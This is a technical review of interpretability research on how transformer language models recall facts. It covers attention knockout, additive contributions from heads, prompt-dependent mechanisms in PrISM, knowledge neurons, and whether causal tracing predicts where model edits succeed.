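Attention knockout tests whether a prediction needs information to pass directly between two positions. It extends the mask $M$ that already hides later positions. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, the experimenter changes the mask in every head $j$ of a layer:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,\,j} = -\infty$$

Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, then measured how much the probability of the predicted token fell. Blocking attention between two positions makes the attention weight between them zero after the softmax.

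Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation in these prompts, reduced it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. A separate analysis of how sensitive the prediction is to each state found the same order. Relation tokens mattered only in the first few layers, while subject tokens mattered until about two-thirds of the way through the network.

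Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually stayed the same if the remaining token was the subject's last. Blocking the last subject token typically reduced the prediction's probability by 50–100%. These results agree with those of causal tracing, but unlike causal tracing, this method adds no noise.

Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to factual recall. GPT models depend heavily on the first position of a text, whatever token is there, and in many CounterFact prompts the subject comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. The lower figure is probably a better guide to running text, where the subject's name rarely comes first.

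Geva and colleagues also separated prompts that begin with the subject from those that mention it later. In both groups, information about the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers. Blocking attention to the relation had a larger and more diffuse effect when the relation came first, which they attribute to the special role of the first position.

Attention knockout, which blocks attention between two positions in some layers, has an acknowledged limitation. It doesn't remove information that already passed between those positions in lower layers. Information about the subject can also reach the last position through a token in between, such as "in". Knockout can therefore show that a direct connection matters, but a small effect doesn't prove that the information was irrelevant.

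### Attribute extraction

Geva and colleagues apply the logit lens to each attention update at the last position to see what attention adds there. They count an extraction event when the update's top word is the word the model finally predicts. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

| Attention from the last position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
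| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All other tokens blocked, including the last position itself | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything blocked except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |

MLP updates at the last position had lower extraction rates, 31.3% in GPT-2 XL and 41.0% in GPT-J, so attention is the more common route in these prompts, though not the only one. The last row of the table supports the account less well for GPT-J than for GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, access to just two positions recovered part of the loss. In GPT-J, the rate with only those two positions open was lower than with all non-subject tokens blocked. GPT-J may therefore need some information from earlier subject tokens.

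Attention can pick out the correct attribute even when it ranks far from the top in the subject's state. In extraction events, the correct attribute had an average rank of about 1,000 in that state but ranked first in the attention update.

Extraction also depends on enrichment. Geva and colleagues took the subject's states from an early layer and fed them to attention in all later layers, as if enrichment had stopped there. This cut the extraction rate by up to half. Freezing the other tokens at an early layer reduced the rate less, so the words for the relation appear to be processed earlier than the subject. Freezing these tokens after the first layer, rather than at their embeddings, raised the extraction rate from 0.05 to 0.59.

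Attention heads may themselves contain some of the associations between subjects and answers. Geva and colleagues multiplied the heads' weight matrices by the embeddings to find which output words each head links to each input token. For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head linked one of the subject's tokens to the predicted word. One head links "iPod" to "Apple", another links the "van" in Philippus van Limborch to "Amsterdam", and a third links "Sven" to "Swedish". The last two are shortcuts, like guessing "Sweden" from Astrid Lindgren's name, and they can't be distinguished from recall just by sampling correct predictions.

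Testing only correct predictions also hides the fact that some false answers show the same flow from the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures the flow from the subject to the last token through attention in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, this flow is as strong for false answers that draw on the subject as it is for correct answers, and it is weak only for false answers that depend little on the subject. Strong flow therefore indicates that the model is using its associations with the subject, whether or not they are true. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) extends knockout to Mamba models, but again mainly with 672 CounterFact prompts that every tested model completes correctly.

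### Adding up partly right answers

In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation determines what attention retrieves from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the relation controlled this retrieval less than they had expected. They argue that several components each favour a different set of words, and that the correct answer gets the highest total score because it is in every set and the model adds the contributions.

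They illustrate the idea with a model that must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the score for "false" is always 1.5. The number 8 scores 1 for "true", so the model answers "false", while 12 scores 2, so it answers "true". Adding the two components lets the model do a task that neither component can do alone.

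A language model can work this way because its components all add to the residual stream, which the model converts almost linearly into logits. Chughtai and colleagues can therefore calculate how much each component adds directly to the logit of each word. They also split a head's contribution by the tokens it attends to, which separates what it reads from the subject from what it reads from the relation. They distinguish four kinds of contribution, all at the last position:

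- Subject heads read mainly from the subject. One head in Pythia-2.8b, their main model, promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and promote many possible answers to it, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read from both, and usually favour the correct answer.
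- MLPs promote many answers that fit the relation. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the top tokens from the MLPs include "Niger" and the beginning of "Burkina Faso".

A head counts as a subject head if its average contribution from the subject's tokens is more than ten times that from the relation's tokens, and as a relation head if the reverse is true. Chughtai and colleagues call these boundaries somewhat arbitrary.

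Here is an example with invented logits for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

| Contribution | Seattle | tower | Chicago | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Each of the four contributions ranks another word above "Seattle": "tower" for the subject heads, "Chicago" for the relation heads, and "Paris" for both the mixed heads and the MLPs. If the vocabulary contained only these four words, the softmax would give "Seattle" at most 34% from any single contribution, but 67% from their sum. Removing the subject heads would change the model's answer to "Paris". The answer would still be "Seattle" if only the relation heads were removed, so an experimenter who did this might wrongly conclude that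 they contribute nothing.

Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea on 106 handwritten prompts for ten relations, and found similar types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model. They attribute an average of 18% of the correct answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLPs, excluding several components that suppress the answer. Even among these short templates, the balance of components varied widely with the relation. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 17% for prompts about sports and by 250% for prompts about countries. Removing the relation heads raised it by 710% for countries but only 11% for the main nutrient in a food.

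The extraction rate doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. A head that promotes "basketball" whenever the subject is Michael Jordan produces an extraction event on a prompt about his sport, even though the relation did not guide it. Changing the relation while keeping the subject fixed is more informative. Chughtai and colleagues did this and found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them for country attributes. This suggests that much of the selection comes from heads that specialize in one kind of attribute, with the relation adding its own candidates separately. But 106 prompts are too few to rule out more selection by the relation elsewhere.

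*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single attention layer without MLPs can recall facts by dividing the work between two heads: one outputs all attributes of the requested type, and the other filters out those that don't belong to the subject. The construction uses artificial sequences with explicit tokens for each relation. The proof shows that a network can work this way, but not that training leads large models to do so.

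### Predictions for natural context

Enrichment at "Needle" can't depend on how the sentence continues, so part of the account certainly applies to running text. The account also predicts that enrichment occurs when other text comes before the name, and when nothing in the text requires a fact about the subject. Geva and colleagues' prompts that put the relation first test this with only a few words before the name.

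The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has indirect evidence from natural text. They cut passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, down to their last few tokens and compared the state at the final token with its state in the full passage. The two states were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, especially for word fragments and words that aren't very common. Even with ten tokens of context, they were usually not the same. This suggests that early layers process mainly the nearest words, so a name deep inside an article should go through much the same early processing as a name in a template. Enrichment in natural text is therefore likely, but the team did not measure it directly because they compared whole states rather than attributes.

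Relation propagation and attribute extraction should vary more. In a template, a fixed phrase right before the answer expresses the relation, and every token outside the subject belongs to that phrase. "The Space Needle went up for the 1962 World's Fair and still dominates the Seattle skyline" has no phrase like "is located in". When the model predicts "Seattle", the cue for a city comes from "dominates the", and "went up for the 1962 World's Fair" is mostly irrelevant. If Geva and colleagues' account is right, the last position should take the relation from "dominates the" and then read the city from "Needle". An experimenter would have to decide which words express the relation before blocking them, which is unnecessary with templates.

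If Chughtai and colleagues are right, subject heads should promote "Seattle" at many points after the name, even where the next word is "and". Relation heads and MLPs should add support when the text clearly asks for a city. They should add less when the cue is vague, leaving "tower" or "skyline" as stronger competitors. Chughtai and colleagues designed their prompts to avoid such competition. They left out "The Eiffel Tower is in", because both "Paris" and "France" are correct, and excluded answers that have common synonyms or already appear in the subject's name. They leave the effect of other kinds of prompts to future work.

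In longer text, the answer may also take a different route to the last position. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that read "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. When they blocked those tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport. The subject's attributes had evidently moved to the word "sport", where the head read them. A paragraph has many more tokens that could hold such information, including pronouns, which the Google DeepMind team suggests may carry information about what they refer to. Chughtai and colleagues warn that assigning a contribution to a source token makes sense mostly for short prompts, because models may store information on tokens in between. If an experimenter blocks attention from the last position to every mention of the Space Needle and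 the model still predicts "Seattle", enrichment may still have supplied the city through another word.

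## The case that the mechanism depends on the prompt

The peak at the last subject token and the fall of up to 60% under attention knockout are both averages over a thousand or so prompts that the model completes correctly. Such an average describes a mechanism only if the model handles most prompts the same way. Saynova and colleagues argue that it doesn't, and that the average mainly reflects the prompts with the strongest effects.

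### Four scenarios and three criteria

To test this, Saynova and colleagues built PrISM, a collection with a separate set of prompts for each of four scenarios. The examples are for GPT-2 XL:

- Exact fact recall: the model has learned the fact and retrieves it. It completes "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore".
- Heuristics recall: the model relies on a superficial cue. It completes "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" with "Ukraine", although Serok Nuvrome is an invented name.
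- Guesswork: the model gives an answer of the right type without confidence. For "Sonar Kollektiv originated in", its first choice is "Russia", but the right answer is Berlin.
- Generic language modelling: the next word is not a fact. The model continues "Nara also enjoyed success in" with "the".

Three criteria separate the scenarios. The first is whether the model is completing a fact. For this, the prompt has to state a subject and a relation, and the predicted word has to be of a suitable type, such as a place after "was born in".

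The second criterion is confidence, which Saynova and colleagues test by putting each subject into several ParaRel wordings of the same relation. They count a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appears for only one. Predictions in between go into neither set.

The third criterion, whether the model used a heuristic, is the hardest to measure. One filter checks whether the answer overlaps with the subject's name. Another puts the name in a prompt like "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and flags the answer if it is among the model's top ten predictions. The last filter replaces the subject with a word like "she" or "it" and applies the same top-ten test. This detects prompt bias, where the prompt's wording suggests the answer regardless of the subject.

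Filters alone can't show whether a model has learned a fact, so Saynova and colleagues also use the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019. The exact-recall set contains only correct, confident predictions for which no filter found a cue and the subject has a page-view score above 1,000. For the heuristics set, they take names from an online generator, because a model can't have learned facts about people who don't exist.

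These rules produce clean examples but leave out many ordinary cases. If the name filter flags "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren, the prompt can't enter the exact-recall set, even if the model has stored her birthplace. For GPT-2 XL, the exact-recall set has 1,322 prompts but covers only 191 facts. The sets for Llama 2 7B and 13B, two larger models from Meta, cover 580 and 601 facts.

The filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions that no filter flagged, even though the names were invented. For example, it connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Saynova and colleagues excluded these predictions, but the exact-recall set could still include others based on similar cues.

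### An audit of 1,209 CounterFact prompts

Saynova and colleagues applied the same filters to the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They found a possible heuristic in 510 of them: prompt bias in 335, name bias in 155 and both in 20. Separately, 365 prompts have subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorized the fact. The two groups overlap:

| Page-view score of the subject | Possible heuristic | No heuristic found | Total |
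|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |

According to the counts, 28 prompts have no score. Only 478 prompts, about 40% of the set, pass both tests. Some of the answers to these may still be guesses, because Saynova and colleagues need several wordings of a fact to measure confidence, and the set has only one prompt per fact.

The audit doesn't show that the model answered the other 60% without recall. As Saynova and colleagues acknowledge, a filter can only show that the model could have used a heuristic. When a relation has few plausible answers, such as someone's religion, the correct answer will often be in the top ten for "he" or "she" even if the model can also recall the fact about the person.

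Their own measurements suggest that most of the prompts flagged for prompt bias do depend on the subject. The filters flagged 355 prompts. In at least 296 of these, adding noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, removed 40% or more of the answer's probability, so the wording alone did not determine the answer. Noise raised the probability in 22 prompts and lowered it by less than 40% in another 37. One of these 59 prompts says that an athlete "professionally plays the sport of ice", where any name would lead to "hockey".

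The audit also found eight prompts that contain the word "not". One is "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", and GPT-2 XL is scored as correct if it adds "French". These prompts contain "not" because GPT-2 XL generated part of the text between the template and the answer.

### Traces for each scenario

An average of indirect effects gives most weight to facts that the model predicts with high probability, because noise has more probability to remove. Saynova and colleagues therefore divide each indirect effect by the size of the total effect for the same prompt:

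$$\text{NIE}(x_i^{\ell}) = \frac{P_{*,\,\text{clean } x_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]}{|P[o] - P_*[o]|}$$

They cap the result between −1 and 1, since a very small denominator can produce extreme values.

This can change which state looks most important. Suppose noise lowers the probability of a recalled fact by 0.80, and restoring the last subject token returns 0.40 of this while restoring the last position returns 0.08. For a guess, noise lowers the probability by only 0.04, and the same two restorations return 0.004 and 0.03. The raw averages are 0.202 for the subject and 0.055 for the last position. The normalized averages are 0.30 and 0.425, so the order reverses. (All these numbers are invented.)

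Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts per scenario. They also repeated the attention knockout of Geva and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, in windows of nine layers. The results for that model were:

| Scenario | Where restoring MLPs matters most | Fall when the subject is blocked | Fall when other tokens are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle layers, last subject token | 80% | 15–45% |
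| Guesswork | Late layers, last position | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | No decisive position | Little or none | 20% |
| Generic | Late layers, last position | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall produced the clear peak that Meng and colleagues reported. Causal tracing on the two Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions. Saynova and colleagues take the exact-recall result as additional support for the localized mechanism, but limit the mechanism to that one of the four scenarios.

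They also traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristics and 330 guesswork prompts. On average, middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token were again decisive, although about two-thirds of the prompts came from scenarios without this pattern. The peak was weaker with normalization. A researcher who saw only the average would probably attribute the mechanism to all the prompts.

The knockout results also differ from the earlier averages. Geva and colleagues' fall of 60% is exactly halfway between the values for exact recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that it averages over these two scenarios. But if the 510 flagged CounterFact prompts behaved like PrISM's heuristics set, blocking the subject would barely affect them, and the average fall would be only about 46% even with a fall of 80% for all the remaining prompts. This rough calculation is another reason to think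 that many flagged prompts involve more than a heuristic.

Most PrISM prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject also blocks the first position, as in many of the earlier knockout experiments. The generic sentences also begin with the subject, but their predictions lost only 7%, so the special role of the first position can't explain most of the gap between 7% and 80%.

The extraction rates support the distinction between recall and guessing. For exact recall, the predicted word ranked first in attention updates at the last position more often than in the earlier experiments. For guesswork, the rate was much lower, though the predicted word appeared further down the list. Saynova and colleagues propose that late MLPs at the last position then raise it to the top, using information about both the subject and the relation. For heuristics, blocking the subject raised the answer's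 probability when the cue was in the wording and lowered it slightly when the cue was in the name.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the scenarios differ in answer probability as well as in the proposed mechanism. Answers to exact-recall prompts generally have higher probabilities than answers to the others, and the main traces use the prompts from each set whose answers have the highest probabilities. For prompts with low-probability answers, the last position mattered more. Saynova and colleagues suggest that either their measure of confidence is flawed or models behave differently when an answer has low probability. If the second explanation is right, some of the difference between the scenarios may be a gradual effect of confidence.

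They also trained a small neural network to identify a prompt's scenario from its trace alone. It was right 72–78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random choice. Individual traces therefore differ between the sets, not only the averages. The reason is unclear, because the network could also have used differences in probability or between real and invented names.

### Wikipedia sentences without a fact

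Only the generic set consists of natural text. Saynova and colleagues took sentences from English Wikipedia that begin with at least part of the article's title and cut each one after at most ten words. They discarded a sentence if the next word in the article began with a capital letter or was a number, because the continued sentence might have stated a fact. For example, they discarded "Doyle won a gold medal in" because the next word was a year. They traced the word the model itself predicted next, such as "other" after "Benjamin later joined a number of".

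Causal tracing showed no critical role for MLPs at the last subject token in these sentences. Saynova and colleagues take this as support for the idea that these MLPs store facts, because the MLPs "do not engage" where no memorized fact is needed.

The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Because of the causal mask, the MLPs at "Ong" compute the same outputs for a Wikipedia sentence and a template that both begin with "Thomas Ong". The rest of the prompt can only affect how later positions use these outputs. The word "the" would be likely after "success in" with almost any subject, so restoring information about Nara can't raise its probability much, whatever the MLPs have added.

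The generic result shows that the early-site peak in causal tracing is specific to predictions that need something from the subject. This rules out one simple objection to the method, that noise at the subject disrupts the whole network. If it did, restoring the early site might help with any prediction, and it doesn't.

The MLPs might still be doing something more general than recalling a stored fact, such as combining the parts of a name or working out whether it belongs to a person or a town. The heuristics set is better evidence on this than the generic set, because an invented Japanese name also has to be put together and recognized as Japanese before the model can predict "Japan". These prompts did not produce the clear peak either. When Saynova and colleagues separated the two kinds of heuristic, the last subject token mattered more, relative to the last position, for cues in names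 than for cues in the wording. Together, these results make fact recall, with some contribution from general processing, the more likely explanation of the peak. However, invented names are a weak substitute for the names of real but obscure people, because the model may process unfamiliar combinations of tokens differently.

PrISM also can't separate the effect of natural text from the effect of having no fact to recall, because only its template prompts contain a fact to recall. A direct comparison would need the natural sentences that Saynova and colleagues discarded, in which the article continues with a name or date that depends on the subject.

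### Different wordings, different neurons

PrISM compares different facts, but a model could also use different components for the same fact when the wording changes. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests this for individual neurons, meaning single entries of the MLP's hidden vector, written $k$ in the description of ROME. A "knowledge neuron" is one that an attribution method marks as important for a particular answer. Earlier work had assumed that each fact has a small, fixed set of knowledge neurons.

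For each wording $q_i$ of a fact, Chen and colleagues find a set of knowledge neurons $\mathcal{N}_i$. Their consistency score is the share of all these neurons that appear for more than one wording:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\big|\{n : n \text{ is in more than one } \mathcal{N}_i\}\big|}{\big|\bigcup_i \mathcal{N}_i\big|}$$

Suppose three wordings of the Space Needle's location give the neuron sets {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, e, f} and {a, g, h, i}. Two of the nine neurons, a and b, occur in more than one set, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. A stricter version would count only neurons that occur in every set, which gives 1/9. Chen and colleagues chose the lenient version so that errors in finding the neurons would matter less.

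They call a fact inconsistent if its score is below 0.1. The spaceship-like tower in the example would pass, although seven of its nine neurons occur for only one wording. They used three attribution methods on ParaRel, with 27,610 facts in 36 relations:

| Model | Inconsistent facts, by single methods | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score of the consistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
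| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 0.21–0.25 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60–61% | 55% | 0.20–0.21 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 82–85% | 77% | 0.16–0.19 |

The last column may be the most informative, since it shows that even among "consistent" facts, about four-fifths of the neurons belong to a single wording. The boundary at 0.1 is a convention, and other thresholds give other shares. The highly significant difference that Chen and colleagues report between the two groups' scores adds little, because they used the same scores to form the groups. The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three build on integrated gradients, a technique that adds up how sensitive an answer is to a neuron as the neuron's activation grows.

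In a separate test, Chen and colleagues set the weights of the neurons identified for one wording to zero and checked whether the model also lost the fact for the other wordings. In LLaMA3-8b, the score for this was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. The edit was only moderately effective even on the original wording, with scores of about 0.3.

Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it damaged the model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%, compared with 18% when the same was done for consistent facts.

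Chen and colleagues propose "query localization" as an alternative, in which knowledge neurons are associated with a query rather than a fact, and attention selects the neurons used to answer it. To test the role of attention, they reduced the high attention scores in each head. This lowered the activations of the knowledge neurons for the current wording and the probability of the answer, while the neurons for other wordings and randomly chosen neurons changed little. Increasing the scores had a smaller effect on the answer, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that attention had already selected the neurons.

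This resembles attribute extraction in Geva and colleagues' account. The causal mask again makes all activations at the subject's tokens identical for "[X] was founded in" and "[X] originated in". If different neurons matter for these two wordings, they must either be at later positions or be active at the subject for both wordings, with their output used for only one. In the second case, enrichment would be the same for both wordings and only extraction would vary.

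Query localization also does not directly contradict Meng and colleagues, because their claim is about layers and positions. Two wordings of a query could use entirely different neurons within the same ten middle layers. ROME changes a whole weight matrix instead of selected neurons, and its edits carry over to most paraphrases in CounterFact.

Some neurons do seem to be useful for several wordings even of inconsistent facts. Chen and colleagues developed an editing method that looks for them. For each neuron, it calculates

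$$\text{CAS} = 0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's average attribution score over all wordings and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A high value means that the neuron contributes strongly and steadily. Erasing these neurons in LLaMA3-8b gave a score of 0.30 on the other wordings of inconsistent facts, against 0.04 for the neurons of a single wording, and raised perplexity by only 9%. So the mechanism depends on the wording in large part, but not completely.

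### Three traces of the Eiffel Tower

Causal tracing can also give different layers for different wordings. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, and use it to look at a few examples in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer of the peak |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
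| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |

The first and third prompts are identical up to "Tower", so the model's states at that token are the same in both. If the peaks are at this token, the four-layer gap between them can't come from a difference in how the model processed the name. Either the model must have used those states differently when processing the later words, or the random noise in the traces must have moved the peak.

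In both Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was among the ten top-ranked words by layer 3, long before the peak. Benz and colleagues suspect a simple association with "downtown". When they tried the prompt "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of", "Seattle" no longer appeared early, though the peak was again at layer 14. Even the field's standard example contains a cue apart from the subject.

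Defenders of the localized mechanism can reply that five traces are weak evidence against it. Meng and colleagues based their claim on averages, and they reported exceptions themselves. A single trace depends on random noise, and the effect at its peak may be only slightly larger than at the layers around it. The peaks are also closer together than they look, because Meng and colleagues used windows of ten MLP layers. A peak at layer 12 covers layers 8 to 17 and a peak at layer 20 covers layers 16 to 25, so even these two overlap.

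Benz and colleagues partly agree. They note that the peaks tended to fall in a similar region and that the variation needs more study before anyone can draw firm conclusions. They claim that causal tracing may be unsuitable for choosing a single layer. To separate noise from a real effect of the wording, an experimenter would have to trace each wording many times and check whether the peaks differ more between wordings than between repetitions of the same one. If they don't, the Eiffel Tower example provides no evidence about the mechanism.

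### Circuits from mixed prompts

The reply about averages answers the Eiffel Tower example but not PrISM, where the average itself was misleading. The same problem has appeared outside factual recall, in research on circuits, the subsets of components that account for a behaviour.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, such as choosing a singular verb after "The book on the table". They identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. They concluded that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can test every template.

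An averaged circuit can score well even when it combines two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They measure faithfulness, where 1 means that a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and these scores did not reveal that it contained two mechanisms. It shared 15% of its connections with the addition circuit only, 55% with the box circuit only and 28% with both, while the remaining 2% were in neither.

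Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other. In 86 pairs this was true in only one direction, and in 7 pairs in neither direction. Even in those 7 pairs, the circuits' connections had a median overlap of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. The near-total separation in GPT-2 small may therefore be an extreme case, or it may partly reflect that those circuits came from single sentences, whereas Rai and colleagues averaged over 600 prompts.

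They suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each one, then averaging within each group. For factual recall, this would avoid deciding in advance what counts as a heuristic or a guess. Their experiments cover four tasks, none of which is factual recall.

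## The case that tracing does not show where a fact is stored

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose a layer for their edits, then took the edits' success as support for the tracing results. This reasoning assumes that an edit works best where the model stores the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found no support for it.

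"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and compared the traces with how well four methods edited those facts. ROME changes a single MLP, by default the one in layer 6. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers. The other two methods fine-tune either one layer or five. ROME and MEMIT make their changes within layers 4 to 9, and their edits worked even though the trace for many facts peaked in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

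The exact layer of a peak depends partly on the settings of the trace. If the experimenter restores ten layers at a time, the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but the value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over the four layers below it. When Hase and colleagues restored fewer layers at a time, the peaks moved towards the first and last layers. They used windows of five layers for most of their analysis, and got nearly identical results with ten.

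### Predicting which edits succeed

The 652 facts come from a tenth of CounterFact, and GPT-J completes all of them correctly. Hase and colleagues used ROME to write a false object $o^*$ into the model at nine different layers, from the first to the last. They measured success with a rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new object's probability that the edit achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o^*] - P[o^*]}{1 - P[o^*]}$$

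If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. They also calculated a tracing effect for each fact and layer. This is the share of the damage from noise that restoring the MLP outputs around that layer repairs, measured at the token where the repair is largest.

If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewriting success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

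A regression can separate the influence of the layer from that of the trace. For fact $f$ and layer $\ell$, with tracing effect $T_{f,\ell}$, the full version is

$$\text{score}_{f,\ell} = \alpha_\ell + \beta_\ell\,T_{f,\ell} + \varepsilon_{f,\ell}$$

The term $\alpha_\ell$ gives each layer its own baseline, and $\beta_\ell$ allows the trace to matter more in some layers than in others. The error $\varepsilon_{f,\ell}$ is what neither predictor explains. Hase and colleagues compared this regression with one that uses only the layer and one that uses only the tracing effect. The table shows how much of the variance ($R^2$) each explains for ROME:

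| Measure of success | Layer only | Tracing effect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Score on paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Score on neighbouring subjects | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The first row is the best-known result, but it is weaker than it looks because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. The choice of layer therefore predicts the score so well mainly because edits in layer 28 do much worse, and little variance remains for the trace to explain. Paraphrases are a better test because the choice of layer leaves 72% of the variance in their scores unexplained. Even there, adding the trace explains only 2.4 percentage points more.

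The best layer to edit also depends on what the experimenter wants from the edit. One measure was how much an edit disturbs the model's general description of a subject, assessed with text the original model wrote after prompts such as "Space Needle is a". Edits at later layers generally disturbed this description less but did worse on most other measures.

Tracing could still show where facts are stored if each fact is spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of it. To check this, Hase and colleagues selected the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three layers besides the peak reached half of its effect. For these facts, adding the trace to the regression explained only 0.2 points more variance in rewrite scores. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with questions instead of templates, and with a localization method that sets activations to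 zero instead of adding noise. All the prompts were short and in English, and neither model was larger than 6 billion parameters.

### Edits that resemble a trace

Writing a false fact differs from tracing in several ways. Tracing measures the probability of the true object, and it starts from a damaged subject. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks that share more features with tracing. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

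| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing adds to the explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Restore the answer that the model gives when noise corrupts the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
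| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even though noise corrupts the subject | 3.2 points |

The last column gives the largest gain in rewrite-score $R^2$ among the four editing methods.

Tracing helped predict edit success only in fact forcing, and even there only a little, mainly with fine-tuning. With ROME, it added just 0.3 points in that task. Comparing the tasks suggests that tracing helped there because of the noisy input, since the choice of target and the direction of the change had little influence. This is plausible because an edit that must produce "Spain" from a corrupted subject has to supply roughly what a restored state supplies in a trace. In practice, however, nobody needs to edit a model for noisy subjects, and even in this task the layer was a much better predictor than the trace.

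Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which internal states carry information about the fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the model's output. They credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. But they object to using traces to choose which layer to edit, and to using a successful edit to confirm a trace.

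### How an edit can work away from the peak

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all layers add to the same residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact. Unlike Meng and colleagues, Hase and colleagues hold that arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a model, which makes it harder to explain why edits succeed in so many layers.

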